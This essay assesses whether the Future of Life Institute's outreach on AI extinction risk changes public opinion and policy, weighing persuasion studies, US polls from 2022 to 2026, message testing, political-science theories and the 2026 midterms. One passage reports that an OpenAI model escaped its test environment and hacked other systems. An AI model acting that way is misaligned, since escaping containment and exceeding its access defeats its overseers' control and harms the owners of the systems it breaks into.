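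There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this study. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, without a comparison group. People who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and their starting estimate of 50% was ten times the median AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares conducted the second survey the same evening, so the results don't show whether any change in opinion lasted.

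Experts were also hard to persuade in an earlier experiment that gave them articles about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that they became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to be sure of.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, paid Americans to read about AI rather than relying on volunteers for the cause. They gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of published articles on catastrophic risks, and analysed answers from 97 of these readers, who viewed AI's effect on society less positively afterwards. The data fitted a change in that view about 147,000 times better than no change, which is overwhelming evidence that the view changed, but not that the change was large.

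The readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, but Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. The packet made people gloomier about AI, but the results were inconclusive on whether it persuaded them that humans could lose control of AI, the belief closest to FLI's message. The researchers questioned people in a single session and did not follow up later.

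In a small pilot posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. It used the example of a young person who inherits a business, much like Max's five-year-old in *Writing Doom*. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a weak test, because people who are asked whether something changed their mind can guess the answer the researcher hopes for.

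Fear of a danger and support for a policy can also change independently. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with dangers other than AI. With an AI system's help, participants spent about six minutes writing a story about how one of these dangers would affect their own lives. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the stories involved cuts to science funding that delayed a medical appointment. In the other, with 894, they involved a cyberattack that disrupted satellites.

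Compared with reading an expert's story on the subject, writing a personal one made the danger feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. It also raised support for action by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites, which divide people less, but they also changed the attitude questions between the experiments. Effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject.

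It is hard to say how easily messages can change opinion on AI risk. The issue doesn't divide Americans by party as sharply as many others do, which should make opinion easier to move, but most adults have already heard a good deal about AI, which may make it harder.

### Which warnings people find convincing

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six themes.

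The authors, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, offer several explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast a process can accelerate, and nobody has personal experience of losing control to a machine. These are plausible, but the test measured only preference. People can rank a message first because they already agree with it, and a message that ranks last can still change some minds.

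Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After* as a film that mobilised the public. In the audience studies from 1983, the evidence that viewers thought more about nuclear war is stronger than the evidence that they acted differently.

A real event may make an extinction warning more believable than any wording can. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions. The first round's script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others. Engagious replaced the warnings with this incident, and its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*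 (2026) reports that catastrophic risk then stopped sounding like fearmongering.

These were focus groups, and Engagious changed other parts of the script as well, so the incident may not explain the whole effect. Engagious also found, more awkwardly for FLI, that people in the first round supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds for the wider public, a campaign could win support for many of FLI's policies without convincing anyone that AI might end humanity.

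### US opinion from 2022 to 2026

Americans became more worried about AI in 2023, and their views changed much less after that. In December 2022, 38% told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. That share rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 and was 50% in 2025.

A second series of surveys shows less change in opinion. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, much as it had in 2022. These results may be compatible with Pew's, because the surveys asked different questions and people can hold mixed views while becoming more worried.

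Opinion was still negative in early 2026, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 17% of adults thought AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be positive and 42% thought it would be negative. Majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In another poll in June, 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI, but that poll offered a neutral option and sampled a different population, so it doesn't show that concern has risen since Pew's poll.

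These figures all describe attitudes. There is less evidence on how important people consider AI relative to other issues, and it suggests a much smaller change, at least until late 2025. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when the Seismic Foundation surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

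Internet searches show a similar pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause and after the extinction statement that leading researchers and company heads signed that May. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is about the most direct evidence available on FLI's own outreach, and it suggests that the letter, though widely covered, made few people curious about extinction. However, people can worry about a subject without searching for it.

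AI may have become more important to voters since then. In June 2026, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). But voters can expect this without making AI a priority themselves, and few pollsters have asked the same open question about the country's biggest problem often enough, and with enough detail on AI, to show whether their priorities have changed.

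### FLI's poll of February 2026

FLI also polled 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026 about the principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The main result, reported in FLI's *New Poll* (2026), was that 80% wanted to keep humans in charge of AI and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. FLI called this a "clear public mandate".

The 80% chose between two statements. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast, the country avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works.

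This wording favours the first statement in at least two ways. That statement combines half a dozen popular ideas, so a parent who cares only about chatbots and children will choose it and count as a supporter of all the others. The wording also offers no middle option, so someone who wants rapid progress with a few firm rules will probably reject the statement that leaves safety to the companies.

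FLI also asked people whether they agreed with single statements. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given, and some of these were hard to oppose. For instance, 77% agreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children.

The most important of these results for FLI is that 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, with strong public support. Only 9% disagreed. But FLI did not offer any other way to make it safe. The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about bans in June, and its results show how much an alternative matters:

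| Proposal | Alternative on offer | Chose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| The same ban | Data centres with AI guardrails | 38% |

On these figures, two-thirds of the voters who chose a ban over no regulation would have preferred strict standards if offered them. FLI's 69% might shrink in the same way. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI Policy Institute asked about banning any system more powerful than today's, while FLI asked only about superintelligence. The institute also found that 82% agreed companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it, which is close to FLI's position.

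FLI is right about the direction of opinion, though. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and a majority supported it each time, from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. FLI also published its questions and results in *AI Principles* (2026), so anyone can check how it phrased the questions.

The poll can't show whether FLI's outreach worked. It took place ten days after FLI launched its Protect What's Human advertisements in five states, too late to serve as a baseline. About 9% of Americans live in those states, so probably only about 90 of the respondents did. A sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which would obscure almost any effect of the advertisements.

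### What else changed people's minds

The timing of Pew's results makes it hard to credit outreach with a trend. Concern jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months FLI published its pause letter, the extinction statement followed, and millions of people first used ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Any of these could have caused the rise. Since then FLI has spent far more on outreach, while Pew's figure has hardly moved. That doesn't prove the outreach failed, because useful products and the industry's advertising may have pushed opinion the other way.

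By 2026 most Americans had their own experience of AI, so they could form opinions about its effects without a campaigner's help. In February, 63% told YouGov (2026) that they had used it, and most said it would reduce the number of jobs. *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (Change Research, 2026) found that same month that 58% of voters said AI had made their lives noticeably different from a few years before. In April, Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reported that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped.

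The effect of FLI's messages is also hard to separate from the effect of the news. FLI uses incidents and job losses in its messages, so a voter may hear about a rogue AI system from the news and then from an FLI video. If that voter becomes worried, the video may have caused all of the worry, some of it or none. FLI's campaigns also tend to attract attention when AI is already in the news, so attention to the campaigns and public worry would rise together even if the campaigns had no effect.

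Surveying the same people repeatedly would help a little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) re-interviewed 1,241 of its respondents between the winter and summer of 2026. If it also asked which films and advertisements they had seen, researchers could check whether viewers' opinions changed more than other people's. But because people choose what to watch, only random assignment would show whether the films and advertisements caused the difference.

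Even a successful film would have almost no visible effect on national polls. If it reached one million American voters and changed the minds of 2% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be 20,000 people, or about 0.01% of roughly 160 million voters. If opinion was evenly divided beforehand and the film had the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found in everyday settings, it would change the minds of between four and five viewers in every hundred. That would be about 45,000 people, or 0.03% of voters.

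*Writing Doom* has probably reached well under a million American voters, since its view count includes repeat plays and viewers abroad. FLI's poll had a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Even if a hundred films each persuaded a different 45,000 people, the total change in opinion would still fall within that margin.

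## Whether public outreach changes policy

A law can fail to pass for years despite support from a large majority, or pass without any visible change in the polls. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much effort to put into public outreach.

### Voters or insiders

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thinks governments will not restrain AI companies until voters press them to. Anthony Aguirre wrote in a 2025 essay that the main thing missing was political and social will, and FLI says it pays video creators because public awareness and understanding are still limited. According to a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, politicians rarely act unless it is clearly in their political interest, so the people who had just signed a statement on extinction risk needed "a relentless campaign" as well as a letter.

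For most of its history, the AI safety movement largely avoided public outreach. Over about ten years, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The effort led people into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, explains that many in the field feared public attention would set off a race to superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger partly inspired the founding of OpenAI.

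Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, still opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are credible experts and a public that vaguely supports regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also expects a movement that takes up everybody's complaints about AI to drop the issue of extinction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the legislation.

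Leicht's warning applies fairly directly to FLI, whose 2026 advertisements are about work and family. Congress could satisfy most people who liked the advertisements by passing a law on chatbots and children that doesn't restrict superintelligence. But if McCoy is right, FLI can't get superintelligence into a bill without allies who joined over other issues.

California gives each side some support. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that SB 1047 applied only to very large or costly models and asked fairly little of their makers. The governor vetoed it despite this moderation. But a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the most advanced models, after a group of experts he had convened reported on the subject. That looks much like patient insider work succeeding on the second attempt.

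ControlAI, which sponsors videos, also began briefing British parliamentarians in September 2024 and asking them to support a public statement about the extinction risk from superintelligence, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a post on LessWrong. More than 100 had supported it by February 2026. ControlAI's earlier report, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, so one meeting could probably teach them a lot.

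A politician's signature on a statement is a much clearer result than a view count, though the statement isn't binding. Videos and briefings may also help each other, since a politician who has received emails from viewers of ControlAI's videos may be more willing to accept a briefing.

### Backlash and hype

Alarming messages about AI can create opponents as well as supporters. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The man police arrested had reportedly written about extinction from AI and posted in the online chat of the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting its critics, but campaigners who warn that everyone may die do have to consider how their angriest listeners will respond. Transformer compares them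 with climate activists, whose decades of dire warnings have led to less violence than one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

Climate change is also the usual example of an issue that split by party. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in 2021 that Republicans had grown more sceptical of climate change partly in reaction to hearing Democratic politicians champion the issue. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier saw a similar split beginning over AI, with Republicans casting doubt on any regulation of the industry and Democrats emphasising consumer protection, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025).

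So far the partisan split on AI is only partial. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress on five aspects of AI policy, from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. The parties' averages were close on every aspect except data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A comment under *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* notes that Britain's Labour government kept the AI safety institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded. FLI's habit of recruiting both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders is a sensible precaution against a wider split.

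A different objection is that frightening talk helps the companies. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the industry's power, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" and asks whom the focus on it serves. A technology that might end the world must be extremely powerful, and investors and governments may conclude that they shouldn't miss out. The institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* adds that in 2023 companies professed deep concern about safety and said they favoured regulation, a promise it calls fickle. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the institute says it would rather campaign on issues rooted in people's lives and attack the industry's power directly.

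The claim that alarm about AI is free advertising for the industry has some merit. In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Anthropic was warning of existential risks while planning the largest share offering in history (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). But by then fear was also reducing public support for the industry. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that executives' warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Investors and OpenAI's president also gave tens of millions of dollars to political groups that oppose strict rules, which they would have had little need to do if alarm only helped the industry.

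### When governments follow public opinion

Political scientists have mostly found that policy follows opinion best when people care about the issue. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion and policy between 1935 and 1979 and found that the two often moved in the same direction, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Paul Burstein reviewed the published research in 2003 and also found that opinion had a substantial effect, which was larger on salient issues. In 2006 he argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers study the issues that pollsters ask about, which tend to be prominent already, while the public has no clear view on most bills.

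In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed US policy changes. After controlling for the preferences of rich people and interest groups, they found that average citizens had almost no influence on the outcomes. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine proposals in ten, so ordinary Americans usually get what they want when the rich do, regardless of which group influenced the policy.

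Pepper Culpepper's 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* may offer the best academic case for FLI's outreach. He studied rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan and argued that managers tend to win when the public isn't paying attention, because they know the subject and lobby constantly. They lose much of that advantage once the issue becomes a public dispute. On this view, FLI only needs to get people to pay attention to AI companies, even if their opinions of those companies stay the same.

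FLI's theory is that the public persuades politicians, but influence also runs the other way. Gabriel Lenz followed the same voters over time for a 2012 book and found that they often chose a politician first and then adopted that politician's policies. If so, a campaigner might reach the public more efficiently through one trusted senator than through many videos. Bernie Sanders, for example, met Nate Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky in February 2026, and he appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish.

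Slow cultural work looks more useful under John Kingdon's idea of a "policy window", from the 1980s. He argued that governments act when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together, often briefly. Years of films and podcasts might seem useless until an accident happens, then help people to understand it. But a campaigner can explain any failure by saying that the window has not opened yet.

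Most of this research is American and relies on correlations, so it can't fully separate the public's influence from the influence of events that affect both voters and officials. It also mostly concerns familiar subjects such as taxes and welfare. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and people's views about it may be less settled and easier for politicians to ignore.

### Tracing a policy back to a film

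To show that outreach changed a policy, a researcher would have to establish that it came before the decision, find a document or witness connecting the two, and rule out other causes that would have been enough on their own. The evidence for the computer security directive that followed the film *WarGames* comes fairly close to meeting this standard.

The evidence that FLI's films changed policy is weaker. The bill on AI and nuclear launches predates the Capitol screening of *Artificial Escalation*, so the screening could not have prompted it. Diplomats watched *Slaughterbots* at the 2017 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but their governments had agreed to hold those talks the year before.

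Lawmakers have referred to two other FLI projects in writing. In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference FLI had organised. In April 2023, a few weeks after FLI's pause letter, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act published their own letter. They referred to FLI's letter, rejected some of its more alarmist statements, accepted its core message and called for a global summit on AI. The timing and the reference are consistent with FLI having influenced them, but its effect is hard to isolate because ChatGPT had already put AI on the front pages and these politicians were already writing a law about it.

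Neither the California resolution nor the pause letter involved the award, the podcast or a contest, and neither produced the policy FLI most wanted. The resolution was not binding. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reported that six months after the letter, companies and consumers had "only accelerated" their adoption of AI.

It can be hard to tell who caused a policy decision, even a dramatic one. In July 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a deal on a proposed moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and the proposal collapsed. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that its author had complained a day earlier about the AI safety movement losing every major policy fight. Blackburn explained her reversal by saying that the moratorium could let technology companies keep exploiting children, creators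 and conservatives. Her explanation is useful evidence because she is the person who changed her mind, but several groups were making the same argument, and politicians choose which reasons to give in public.

Ruling out similar traces of the award, podcast or contests would require a systematic search of hearing transcripts, bills and parliamentary debates, most of which are public. FLI could help by naming the policy projects that it says grew out of its 2019 summit. Even a thorough search would miss a good deal of influence. For example, a congressional aide who hears an idea on Gus Docker's podcast and later puts it in a bill has no reason to mention its source.

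### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The US elections of 3 November 2026 tested whether voters were concerned enough about AI for it to affect their votes. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on AI, mainly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still open, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale.

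How much voters cared depends on how pollsters asked:

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote (free choice) | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of any option |
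| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were | 56% said crucial or major |

The first two figures come from Hashim and colleagues. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports the third, from a Republican polling firm, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the fourth. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but American networks usually share an exit poll, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

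The answers are compatible, because somebody who voted on the cost of living may blame data centres for the electricity bill, and then say yes when a pollster asks whether data centres mattered. The free-choice question is the better test of salience, and on that question AI ranked far below the economy, which 22% named. AI still ranked above crime, guns and racism in the battleground version of the same poll, a large change for a subject that hardly affected the previous election.

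Voters had much clearer views on data centres near their homes. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their community, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Campaigns evidently thought the subject could win votes. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but most of the Democratic messages that Hashim and colleagues describe attacked tax breaks for data centres. Brad Carson, who leads a network of pro-safety political groups, argues that a small number of voters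 who feel strongly about an issue can swing an election even if most people put other issues first. Gun control and abortion have worked that way, and AI might too, but nobody has yet shown how many voters feel that strongly about it.

Newsweek found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records favouring faster adoption of AI. This finding needs a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats. If most of them had similar records, the party's unpopularity would be enough to explain the losses.

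In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had not decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but he thought the election result had made strong federal legislation much more likely. Democrats had called AI a top priority, and their majority would leave them only a few votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need, although President Trump would have to sign any law. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas about chip exports, military uses and how companies test their models.

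AI policy may change because of an election in which most people voted on other issues. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Even if that is right, the anxiety had many sources besides films and podcasts.

- **The news** did much of the work. In September many politicians demanded immediate action after what Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, called disturbing news from Anthropic.
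- **Political money** was plentiful. Pro-safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million on the elections, against $27.9 million from groups that favour lighter rules, by Gage's count. FLI had budgeted at most $8 million for its own advertisements.
- **FLI's other work** ran at the same time. Its 2026 newsletters describe a legal brief, an assembly in Washington and a visit to Pope Leo XIV, and Max Tegmark met lawmakers and advisers from both parties.

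Tegmark told TIME in August that he had seen more change in American policymaking in the past three months than in the previous decade. By then, FLI had been giving awards for nine years and podcasting for eleven. A run of alarming events explains such a sudden shift better than slow cultural persuasion does, unless Kingdon was right and the years of persuasion had prepared people for the events.

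### What else the money could buy

Money spent on outreach can't pay for research or lobbying. FLI's media and outreach cost $5.8 million in 2025, excluding staff pay. Meta spent the same amount on federal lobbying in one quarter of that year, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Anthropic spent $1.01 million in a quarter, a record for the company. At that rate, the $8 million FLI set aside for advertisements would have covered nearly two years of lobbying. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that a coalition of foundations gave the Center for Democracy and Technology $500,000, partly for work on legislation and regulation. FLI's $8 million could instead have funded 16 grants of that size.

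The argument is stronger against the advertising campaign and the accelerator than against the contests and the award. All the prizes in the 2025 contest totaled about a quarter of one such grant, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the award, might not give the same money to lobbyists.

FLI can't freely move its outreach money into politics, because American tax law limits how much a charity may spend on lobbying and forbids it to support candidates. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of a pro-safety political network, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. FLI could not directly copy all of that network's election work.

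Direct advocacy often fails too. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues on which people lobbied in Washington. They reported in a 2009 book that the side with more money won only slightly more often, largely because most policies did not change. The AI industry's best-known political network, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered on election night. A donor who moved a million dollars from films to lobbyists would still be unsure of changing policy.

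Public outreach is also hard to compare with lobbying or research because they have no common unit of measurement. Minutes watched is a rough way to compare videos, but not to compare a video with a meeting in a senator's office or a paper on alignment. A fair comparison would require estimating how much each raised the chance of a good law, and how much that law would reduce the risk. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years will also give less weight to a film that might inspire a student to become an official in 2040.

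The timing does favour direct work with lawmakers for now. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill on the most advanced AI in early 2027. Lawmakers will settle its wording long before a new film or contest could change many minds, and FLI will need people who can explain to them in person why the bill should cover superintelligence.
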